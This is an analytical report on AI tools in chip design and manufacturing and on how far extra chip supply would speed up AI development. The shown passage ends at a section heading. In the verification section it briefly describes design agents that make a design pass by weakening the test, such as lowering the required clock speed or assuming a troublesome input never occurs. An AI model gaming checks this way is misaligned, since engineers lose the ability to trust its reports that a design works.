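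While wafers are scarce, shrinking a chip design is valuable because the number of good dies per wafer rises by a larger percentage than the die area falls. If designers shrink an 8 square centimetre die by 5% without losing performance, about 5% more dies fit on each wafer, and each die is less likely to contain a defect. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, the share of dies that work rises from 44.9% to 46.8% under a Poisson model, so the fab produces nearly 10% more good dies. Finishing the design a few months sooner only brings forward whatever improvement the new chip contains, without increasing output per wafer.

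### Floorplanning as a game

Engineers build each block of a processor from macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are tiny circuits for simple logic. A block can contain hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go. Bad positions lead to long wires, which slow signals and use more power, and to congestion, where an area doesn't have room for all the wires that have to pass through it.

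Human designers typically work by trial and error, and a difficult block can take them weeks or months. They can't try every layout, because there are about 10^293 ways to place 100 macros on a grid of 900 cells, though macros would overlap in many of them.

Google's method, which it later named AlphaChip, treats floorplanning as a single-player game. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes how the software divides the block into a grid and places one macro in a valid cell at each move. The state of the game consists of the connections between components, the positions of the macros already placed, and the next macro. A neural network uses this state to give each free cell a probability.

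After the last macro, a conventional program adds the standard cells. The original version used a force-directed method, which treats wires like springs that pull connected cells together. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a newer academic program called DREAMPlace. The software then scores the layout:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

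The estimated wire length of a connection is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around all the points it joins. For points at (1, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 6), this is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. If λ and γ are both 0.5, a layout with wire length 100, congestion 8 and density 6 scores −107. A layout with a shorter wire length of 98 but congestion 16 and density 8 scores worse, at −110.

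The network learns slowly because it gets a reward only at the end of the game, so Google pre-trains it on earlier chip blocks before using it on a new one.

The reward also only approximates what engineers want. They learn a block's real speed, power and area only after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire, which takes too long to repeat for each layout tried in training. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* lists factors that a wire-length score misses, such as power delivery and the empty margin around each macro, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

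### What Google reports from its own chips

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They reported that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area, and that Google had used it in designing its next TPU.

In September 2024, Google gave figures for three TPU generations, comparing AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own engineers:

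| TPU | Blocks laid out by AlphaChip | Average reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2% |

The growing number of blocks is good evidence that Google's engineers found the tool useful, since a bad layout would have damaged an expensive product. But the gain for the whole chip is probably small. If wires use 30% of a block's power, and that power falls in proportion to wire length, making the wires 6.2% shorter saves less than 2% of the block's power. Shorter wires can also make a block faster or smaller, but Google didn't publish speed and area results for each TPU.

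The averages may also overstate how good AlphaChip's layouts are. If engineers used its layout only where it beat their own, and Google averaged over those blocks, the average would show an improvement even if AlphaChip's layouts were usually worse.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Andrew Kahng, a chip design professor at the University of California, San Diego, at first supported the 2021 paper and wrote a welcoming commentary for *Nature*. But outsiders couldn't repeat the main experiment because Google kept its TPU blocks secret. In 2022 Google released code called Circuit Training, and Kahng's group rebuilt the missing parts. At a 2023 conference, the group presented a comparison of Google's method with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s.

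Simulated annealing starts with any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ ÷ T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. With Δ = 2, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 4 but 2% at 0.5. The search can therefore escape from a mediocre layout early on, and later it rarely accepts changes that raise the cost.

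Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, reviewed the San Diego test and an earlier one by a team at Google. He concluded in 2023 that Google's method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was slower than the software alternatives. He also alleged errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the research in the *Nature* paper. One objection was that Google's code started with component positions from a commercial tool, which could have given it part of the answer. Google replied that it used those positions only to group the standard cells. *Nature* stated in a note added to the paper in September 2023 that the paper's performance claims were in question, and Kahng retracted the commentary.

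A year later, *Nature* published an addendum in which the Google team explained the method further, and the paper stands. Google also released a network that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, then answered the critics directly. They objected that the 2023 test had

- skipped pre-training, so the network couldn't learn from earlier designs;
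- used a twentieth as many programs to collect practice games, and half as many GPUs;
- stopped training before the results had levelled off;
- used test designs that don't represent modern chips.

The objection about pre-training is the most serious, because AlphaChip's main selling point is that it improves with experience, and testing a network trained from scratch can't measure that. But Google had not released a pre-trained network at the time, and few outsiders have enough modern chip blocks to train one. The test did show that someone training from scratch with the public code had little reason to prefer it to a much simpler method.

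Cheng, Kahng and colleagues addressed several of the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which they later extended to cover the AlphaChip release. They built public test designs for processes below 10 nanometres, tested Google's network both fine-tuned and trained from scratch, and used a commercial tool to measure the power, speed and area of the finished layouts. They also strengthened simulated annealing by running many searches in parallel and letting the best ones replace the worst. They say nobody has yet confirmed Google's claims about pre-training or about how well the method scales to larger designs.

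Better experiments on public designs may not settle the dispute, because Google can still reply that its own blocks are larger and more like the ones its network was trained on. Google could settle it by giving an outside team its TPU blocks and equal computing time for each method, but the blocks are trade secrets. Both sides also have commercial interests. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells design software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded Ricursive Intelligence to extend the idea.

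AlphaChip therefore clearly makes layouts good enough for production, but it hasn't been proven better than the best conventional methods. Ricursive doesn't appear to have published measurements from a finished chip of its own, so the case for the company still rests largely on its founders' work at Google.

### Removing bits and tuning software

AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, changes a chip's code rather than its layout. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google used it on an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI models, and it found unnecessary bits in the circuit.

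A circuit can have more bits than it needs. For example, the sum of four numbers between 0 and 15 is at most 60, which fits into 6 bits. If the designer sets aside 8, two of them take up area and power without affecting the result. Real cases are harder to spot because whether a bit matters may depend on several later steps.

Google's engineers checked AlphaEvolve's change to the circuit and included it in an upcoming TPU. But according to the company's technical paper, the software that turns code into circuits made the same saving by itself at a later stage. AlphaEvolve probably added little to the finished chip, but it showed that a language model could improve a circuit that experts had already optimised.

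Commercial optimisers usually tune the settings of the design software without changing the circuit's function. A tool that places cells and routes wires has many settings, such as how much extra area to accept for more speed, and a full run can take days. DSO.ai from Synopsys (2020) and Cerebrus from Cadence (2021) use reinforcement learning to choose which combinations of settings to try next.

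In 2023, Synopsys reported that customers had become more than three times as productive with DSO.ai and had cut power by up to 25%. It also quoted SK hynix as reporting a 5% smaller die. Cadence promised up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area. These are the best results from companies that sell the software. The gains depend on how well engineers had already chosen the settings, so a team that has spent months tuning an AI accelerator may gain much less than one that had little time for tuning.

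A smaller die, such as SK hynix's, lets a fab produce more chips. Higher productivity among design engineers does so only if they use the saved time to improve the design. Otherwise, the company gets the same chip sooner or with fewer people.

### Agents that write the design

The newest tools write circuit code and also tune the software that processes it. In September 2025, Synopsys was still demonstrating the first prototype of AgentEngineer, its technology for design agents (Synopsys, 2025). By July 2026, it was presenting agents built with NVIDIA that it described as fully autonomous and able to work for long periods (Synopsys, 2026). *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that September that the company planned to make a platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year.

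Wang notes that Synopsys reported speedups of up to 50 times in one process that produces validated circuit code. Cognichip says its program can shorten chip design from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Wang warns against multiplying or comparing such figures because each covers a different task and starts from a different baseline.

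If writing and validating the code takes 20% of an 18-month design project, doing that work 50 times faster would save only about three and a half months.

Results were less impressive in a student competition described in *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath et al., 2026), where teams had to extend a small processor by prompting language models. Of the 604 participants, 69% had never used Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Only 22 of the 108 teams completed all four phases, which covered working code, speed and power, security, and physical layout. Two winning designs passed the final layout checks for an old 130-nanometre process, and their team sent them for manufacture.

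The competition had no comparison group working without AI, and some of the 86 other teams may have lost interest. Beginners' results are also a poor guide to what professionals can do with the same models. Still, many of the students could not have started such a project without AI, and those who finished relied on conventional tools to identify which of the models' suggestions were wrong.

### What AI did for OpenAI's Jalapeño

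The best-known chip with a documented contribution from AI is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished files to the fab. The company believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind.

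Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of SemiAnalysis, counted about 16 months because they started from an earlier point, the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. That is still fast compared with the two to three years that Goldie gives for a cutting-edge chip. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reported that OpenAI had cut the typical timeline in half.

How much of this came from AI is unclear. OpenAI said its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process", but it also credited close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers and Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted that the companies had disclosed few details.

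In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that engineers had used AI to explore different ways of building parts of the chip and to shorten the rounds of design, measurement and checking. AI also helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip without missing its schedule. AI therefore improved the design as well as speeding up the design process, but OpenAI didn't say how much computing power the optimisation added. In November, OpenAI described the circuit improvements in more detail and said it was applying the same approach to AMD hardware. It had also used its models to improve existing processor cores and to design one from a specification.

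OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt on the finished chip as on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, using three language models that anyone can download. Shan and colleagues benchmarked the chip in OpenAI's labs with their own test suite. They called it industry-leading and said this was unusual for a company's first chip.

This doesn't mean Jalapeño gets that much more out of scarce chipmaking capacity. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips. Multiplying by the rated power again gives the throughput per accelerator:

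| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per watt (Nvidia = 1) | Jalapeño's work per accelerator (Nvidia = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

On the two larger models, a Jalapeño did about a fifth less work than an Nvidia GPU at peak throughput. It also has less memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, it carries 216 gigabytes of HBM, three quarters as much as the GPU in a GB300. Its work per gigabyte was therefore only about 2% to 11% higher on these models. A data centre that is short of power would benefit greatly from the chip, but if memory limits production, replacing Nvidia's GPUs with Jalapeños would add little computing power. Jalapeño compares better when users want fast responses, where OpenAI reports 2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance.

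Most of the efficiency of OpenAI's chip probably comes from its specialisation for language models rather than from AI-designed circuits. OpenAI designed the chip to move less data, and Tom's Hardware describes 64 slices of computing cores, each paired with its own slice of memory. Human engineers could have chosen this architecture without AI, and nobody has built a version without the AI contributions for comparison.

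After the design was complete, OpenAI's engineers also used AI to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. If those parts took 40% of the running time and became 1.6 times faster, the whole model would run about 18% faster. Engineers can install new kernels on chips that are already running, without making new masks or wafers.

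Jalapeño contributes indirectly to developing new models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others for training. The chip can take over serving users and so free other accelerators, but OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026.

Faster design could eventually improve chips in another way. Designers usually have to guess which AI models will be popular when their chip comes out, perhaps two or three years later. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could evaluate thousands of candidate designs in weeks, so engineers could tune a chip to the models in use at the time. Specialised chips like Jalapeño would benefit most because a wrong guess does them the most harm. Designers would still have to do some guessing because chips take time to manufacture.

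### Why checking takes longer than writing

Mistakes in chips are harder to fix than mistakes in software because they may require new masks and another fabrication run. If a failed first chip delays a project by six months, saving one month by checking less is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of failure by less than 17 percentage points.

Engineers can't check a circuit by trying every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Simulation covers only a tiny fraction of them. Formal verification can prove that a circuit behaves correctly for all inputs, but engineers first have to define correct behaviour precisely, and proofs about large parts of a chip can take too long to compute.

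Intel's Pentium 4 had an accuracy requirement of 99.9999999999%, or one error in a trillion, according to *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Chinese project to automate processor design completely. The paper argues that such standards fundamentally conflict with language models, which produce likely answers rather than guaranteed ones. The project therefore uses software to check each result and has the model repair its errors.

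Having an AI agent try many design variants works well when software can check each one exactly. For arithmetic circuits, software can often prove that a new version computes the same results as the old one. An agent can then try thousands of unusual variants, and the software rejects every wrong one. This is probably why the best-documented AI improvements, in Google's TPU and in Jalapeño, involve arithmetic circuits.

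For much of the rest of a chip, the hard part is deciding what to check. Wang gives the example of a request to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer in every clock cycle, a certain average during bursts of traffic, or a guaranteed delay when the receiver is busy. An agent may choose the wrong meaning and then write tests that confirm its mistake. A second agent's review helps less than it appears to, since both agents may have learned from the same data or received the same faulty specification.

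Agents can also make a design pass by weakening the test. An agent that has to meet a speed target could lower the required clock speed or assume that a troublesome input never occurs. Wang proposes keeping the requirements and the official checks where the agent can't change them. Someone still has to write those requirements and decide whether a failed test is due to a fault in the circuit or in the test itself.

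In the 2024 survey that Wang cites, 75% of projects were late and only 14% of chips worked at the first attempt, down from 24% in 2022. More companies now attempt complicated chips, and the figures are self-reported in a study that a design software company sponsored, so the decline doesn't show that engineers or their tools got worse. A chip that fails the first time may also need only a small correction. The survey predates the 2026 agents, so it can't show whether they have improved the success rate, but it shows how much time better checking could save.

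AI agents can do some of this checking too. They can write tests, search for inputs that break a circuit, and trace a failure back to the code. They can also search for the steps of a formal proof, which other software then checks. OpenAI says its models shortened the verification of Jalapeño. If agents become good at this, checking could speed up almost as much as writing has, at least where engineers can state the requirements exactly.

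Some tests can only be run on the physical chip. OpenAI had samples of Jalapeño running in its lab by June 2026, but in late August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing to operate it at scale.

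## How soon, and by how much, would extra chips speed up AI development?

The time a chipmaking improvement takes to reach AI developers depends mainly on whether it is a new process recipe in a running fab, a new chip design, or a new fab.

### From the fab to a trained model

Fabs rarely publish how long they take to process a wafer. People usually cite a 2021 figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wang uses these numbers only as a historical reference. Newer nodes tend to need more steps, so processing time has probably not fallen much since.

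Epoch AI has more recent estimates for the later stages. It assumes that a fab finishes a wafer about 10 weeks before the chip company sells the accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight. Epoch AI assumes installation takes roughly another three months, based on typical times at cloud companies such as CoreWeave. On that assumption, companies had sold chips with the computing power of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million H100s' worth were running.

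The table combines these estimates with the design times from OpenAI and Goldie. The times for testing recipes and samples, making masks, building and ramping up fabs, and training models are round-number assumptions.

| Stage (months) | New recipe in a running fab | New chip design on an existing node | New fab for an existing chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–3 (testing the recipe) | 9–36 (design) | 24–36 (construction and equipment) |
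| Masks | – | 1–2 | Made during construction |
| Samples or ramp-up | – | 6–10 | 6–12 |
| Wafer processing | 0–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Wafer testing and packaging | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Installation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training a model | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Total | 9–20 | 27–65 | 41–65 |

A new recipe for one of the last process steps can help within days, because wafers reaching that step are almost finished, while a new recipe for one of the first steps takes months to help. Companies can get a new design into volume sooner by starting volume production before they finish testing samples, but they may have to scrap those wafers if the tests reveal a fault.

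Installing a new type of server rack may take longer than three months. Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, expects customers to install most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks only in 2029, although Nvidia announced them for 2027.

Extra chips can also help before anyone trains a new model on them, by running experiments or serving customers. These uses skip the training stage, so a new recipe starts to help after 6 to 14 months.

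### How much time faster design saves

To estimate how far AI tools could shorten a whole chip project, Wang divides it into five stages:

new time ÷ old time = h + w₁ ÷ s₁ + w₂ ÷ s₂ + … + w₅ ÷ s₅

Each w is a stage's share of the original time, each s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and h is the extra time engineers spend integrating the AI tools and documenting and approving their work. Wang's central case for a custom chip is:

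| Stage | Share of original time | Speedup | Time left, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 4× | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2× | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25× | 16.0% |
| Fabrication, assembly and production tests | 20% | 1.03× | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished design | 10% | 1.2× | 8.3% |
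| Extra time for the AI tools | – | – | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | 1.47× | 68% |

Engineers write the circuit code four times faster, but the project takes only 32% less time. The reduction is 14% in Wang's cautious case and 50% in the most optimistic one.

All these inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, and Wang stresses that the shares aren't industry averages. But other plausible numbers are unlikely to remove the basic limit on the speedup. Even if AI eliminated the first two stages in the central case, the project would still take 47% of its original time.

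The percentage saving is smaller for the whole chip loop, because Wang's project ends when the chip qualifies for production. If the project originally took 36 months, and volume production, packaging, installation and training took another 14, the central case cuts the total from 50 months to 38.5, or by 23%. Companies may also use faster tools to attempt more complicated chips, in which case the project might not get shorter.

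Avoiding failed chips could save more time than speeding up fabrication. If a second attempt adds six months, and AI lowers the share of projects that need one from 80% to 40%, the average project finishes 2.4 months sooner. The 3% speedup in fabrication shortens a 36-month project by only about six days.

AI could also shorten the testing of finished chips, which would help while testers are scarce. Wang cites a study of NXP chips that each go through 41 to 164 tests. The study proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the tests for some of the chips. The percentage of time saved could be quite different, because some tests take longer than others, and the study didn't rule out that more faulty chips would reach customers.

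### Converting chips into months

A gain in chips is worth as much time as the supply of AI compute would have needed to grow by the same amount anyway:

months gained = doubling time × log₂(gain)

Doubling the number of chips is worth exactly one doubling time. A cleaner fab could deliver 17% more dies, which is 0.23 doublings and therefore worth 0.23 of a doubling time.

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that the world's total AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a 17% gain equals 1.6 months of growth. A newer analysis from October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At this slower rate, the same gain equals 2.0 months.

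The seven-month doubling time is for all chips in use, and the nine-month one is for sales of new chips. The total grew faster because sales rose roughly sixfold in 2023, when the existing stock was small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate, so nine months is the better number for the future. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

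Most of the improvements in chip factories are worth much less than two months:

| Improvement | Gain in accelerators | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| AI defect classification, as reported at the SEMI workshop | 0.3% | 1 day |
| 2% more N3 wafers, all used for AI | 3.3% | 13 days |
| A fifth fewer defects, if the company can sell most dies with broken blocks | 4% | 15 days |
| A fifth fewer defects, if every defect ruins a die | 17% | 2 months |

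Each of these gains comes only once, and only if packaging and memory keep up. New chip generations can bring further gains. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled. The average chip was about 21% more powerful than a quarter earlier because newer models made up a larger share of shipments.

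The faster a company's compute grows, the less time it saves from a given increase in chip supply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. If compute grows as fast as spending, 17% more chips would save Anthropic 1.4 months and OpenAI 1.7 months.

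The time saved also depends on what the chips do. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A 17% gain saves only 1.2 months at the faster rate.

### New chips join an existing stock

Even the two months take years to arrive in full, because a better fab improves the supply of new chips while AI companies continue to use their old ones. Suppose sales have long grown 2.5-fold a year and no chips are retired. If deliveries then rise by 17% above this trend, total compute after t years is higher by

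17% × (1 − 2.5^(−t))

The part in brackets is the share of the stock that would have arrived since the improvement.

| Time since deliveries rose | New chips' share of the stock | Gain in total compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 3.5% | 0.4 months |
| 6 months | 37% | 6.2% | 0.8 months |
| 1 year | 60% | 10.2% | 1.3 months |
| 2 years | 84% | 14.3% | 1.7 months |
| Long run | 100% | 17% | 2.0 months |

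These shares fit Epoch AI's statement that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI compute. If companies retire old chips, the gain arrives somewhat sooner.

The calculation assumes that every buyer gets 17% more chips. But the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute. If they used a fifth of it and got all the additional chips, their compute would eventually rise by 85%.

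### How much of AI progress comes from compute?

AI models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute, so two months of growth in compute may be worth less than two months of AI progress. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, which is equivalent to 2.6 doublings of compute a year. If training runs grow as fast as chip sales, growth in compute adds another 1.3 doublings, for a total of 3.9. If algorithms would improve just as fast without the extra compute, 17% more compute is worth 0.7 months of progress.

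But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the 17% gain is worth 1.0 months. This measure covers only one old and fairly easy target, so it may miss algorithms that help larger models or improve other skills.

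Evidence from Anthropic supports a large role for algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

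An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about a month. The cluster would be only 0.6% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, so a few percent more chips would make little difference to whether a leading company could train a model using 10^26 operations.

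Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because companies need compute for much more than the final training run. They use it to test new algorithms, run the AI agents that help with research, and serve customers, whose payments fund more chips.

Some algorithms also need a lot of compute to be useful. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which only parts of a model are active at a time. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25, so a company with fewer chips would gain much less from it. Simply dividing progress between algorithms and compute therefore understates compute's contribution.

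### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and many tests involve training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling only research compute makes progress 37% faster, and increasing it by 17% makes progress 7.3% faster. Doubling only labour, which includes the work of both people and AI, makes progress 46% faster.

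After a year at that pace, algorithms would be almost a month ahead. If the company also had 17% more compute for training, its total lead would be about 1.3 months of AI progress, based on Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms. The lead could keep growing after that, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The exponents are uncertain, and the true effect depends on what researchers lack. If they have many good ideas but too few chips to test them, 17% more compute could make progress nearly 17% faster. If they already have spare chips, it might add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also treat the compute needed to run AI researchers as a separate possible bottleneck, since even a capable AI model can't do much research if the company can run only a few copies.

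*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a stronger link. It models the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In this model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. If all algorithmic progress depended on compute, a 17% gain would be worth the full two months rather than 0.7 months. But task length and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019, as have other things, such as investment in AI, so we can't tell from the historical trend how much compute contributed by itself.

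Anthropic's recent progress provides a more direct test, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration over the past year to AI itself, but he argues that this share falls below 50% after accounting for growth in research compute.

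This argument rests partly on Anthropic's strong incentive to give its researchers more compute if AI made them more productive. Tadepalli assumes that the company increased their compute in proportion to their productivity. The public report can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and it gives a snapshot of its own allocation. Regular figures would make such claims easier to test.

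In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, from January 2027, AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research on more capable models. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI research) by about a year.

The conversion formula gives a similar answer. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company today, this research takes up 64% of compute, so the limit would cut research compute by a factor of 4.3, or 2.1 doublings. A company whose compute doubles every six months would need about 13 months to make up the difference. A company can cut or expand its research compute this much by reallocating chips it already has, while a cleaner fab would give researchers only 17% more compute, even after several years.

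## Is the loop visible in the record so far?

Chipmakers have used AI tools for years, so if the tools add a lot of compute, the effect should be visible in sales, prices or yields. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates sales by quarter and chip type, so we can separate growth in the number of accelerators from growth in performance per chip.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the compute sold per quarter rose 2.9-fold, from 1.36 million H100-equivalents to 3.89 million. The number of accelerators sold rose only 1.2-fold, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million, so the average accelerator sold became 2.4 times as powerful. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so these growth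 figures are approximate.

Much of the 2.4-fold increase came from putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia sold 61% of the compute in the later quarter. Its Hopper accelerators, such as the H100, have one processor die, while its newer Blackwell accelerators have two. Counting dies as well as accelerators gives this breakdown of Nvidia's growth:

| Factor | Change over the year | Share of the growth |
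|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold | ×0.97 | −3% |
| Dies per accelerator | ×1.86 | 59% |
| Fewer slowed-down chips for China | ×1.27 | 23% |
| Computing power per full-speed die | ×1.25 | 21% |
| Nvidia's total | ×2.85 | 100% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the factors multiply. The slowed-down chip is the H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It counts as 15% of an H100, so when it almost disappeared from sales in 2025, the average rose without any technical progress.

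Newer nodes contributed very little to that year's growth. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia made Hopper and Blackwell with closely related processes, 4N and 4NP. The 3-nanometre accelerators from Google and AMD accounted for only 6% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025. Newer nodes should contribute more to growth in 2026 and 2027, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon move to N3.

Smaller number formats, which are less precise, make a chip faster without any improvement in the fab. They don't affect this breakdown because it counts 8-bit operations throughout, but they have mattered over longer periods. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second grew by around 20% a year, and that smaller formats and tensor cores (circuits specialised for multiplying matrices) brought further gains. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts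 the growth in 16-bit performance at 36% a year.

### Where the additional dies came from

Nvidia sold 80% more dies, which required more wafers, a higher yield or both. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports that TSMC expected to ship eleven times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, or growth of 82% a year. That figure covers all of TSMC's AI customers and a longer period, but it suggests that more wafers can explain nearly all of the growth in dies. Yield probably didn't rise much, since the process was already mature.

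Some of the wafers came from new capacity, and others were diverted from products such as phones. For example, if TSMC's total output at advanced nodes had grown by 25% a year, AI's share of it would have had to grow by 46% a year to produce the 82%. That share could grow a lot, because accelerators used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). High-performance computing, which includes ordinary processors as well as accelerators, brought in 68%.

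### How much could AI tools have added?

For a rough upper limit, suppose AI tools produced the entire 25% gain in computing power per die and, in the same year, raised fab throughput by 5% and the number of good dies by 3%. The last two figures are near the top of what McKinsey and the Swiss factory reported. These gains would multiply compute by 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.03, or 1.35, which is 29% of Nvidia's growth on the logarithmic scale.

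The true share is almost certainly much lower, because Nvidia's engineers designed a new architecture and AI tools mostly helped with details. If the tools added 5% per die rather than 25%, the share would be 12%, even with the same generous gains in the fab. If the gains were 1% in each of the three places, it would be 3%. Improvements made before the third quarter of 2024 don't count here because they raised sales in both quarters.

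Google's chips are a test case because Google has documented how its AI system, AlphaChip, helped lay them out. Its Trillium chip (TPU v6e) has 4.7 times the peak computing power of the TPU v5e. The 6.2% shorter wires in AlphaChip's layouts can explain only a tiny part of that increase.

The upper limit excludes any time AI tools saved. Nvidia's quarterly compute grew by 25% between the second and third quarters of 2025. If AI had brought the company's whole supply forward by three months, it would have added that 25% to the third quarter. But this would have required the wafers, memory and packaging, as well as the design, to be ready three months earlier.

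### Have the trends changed?

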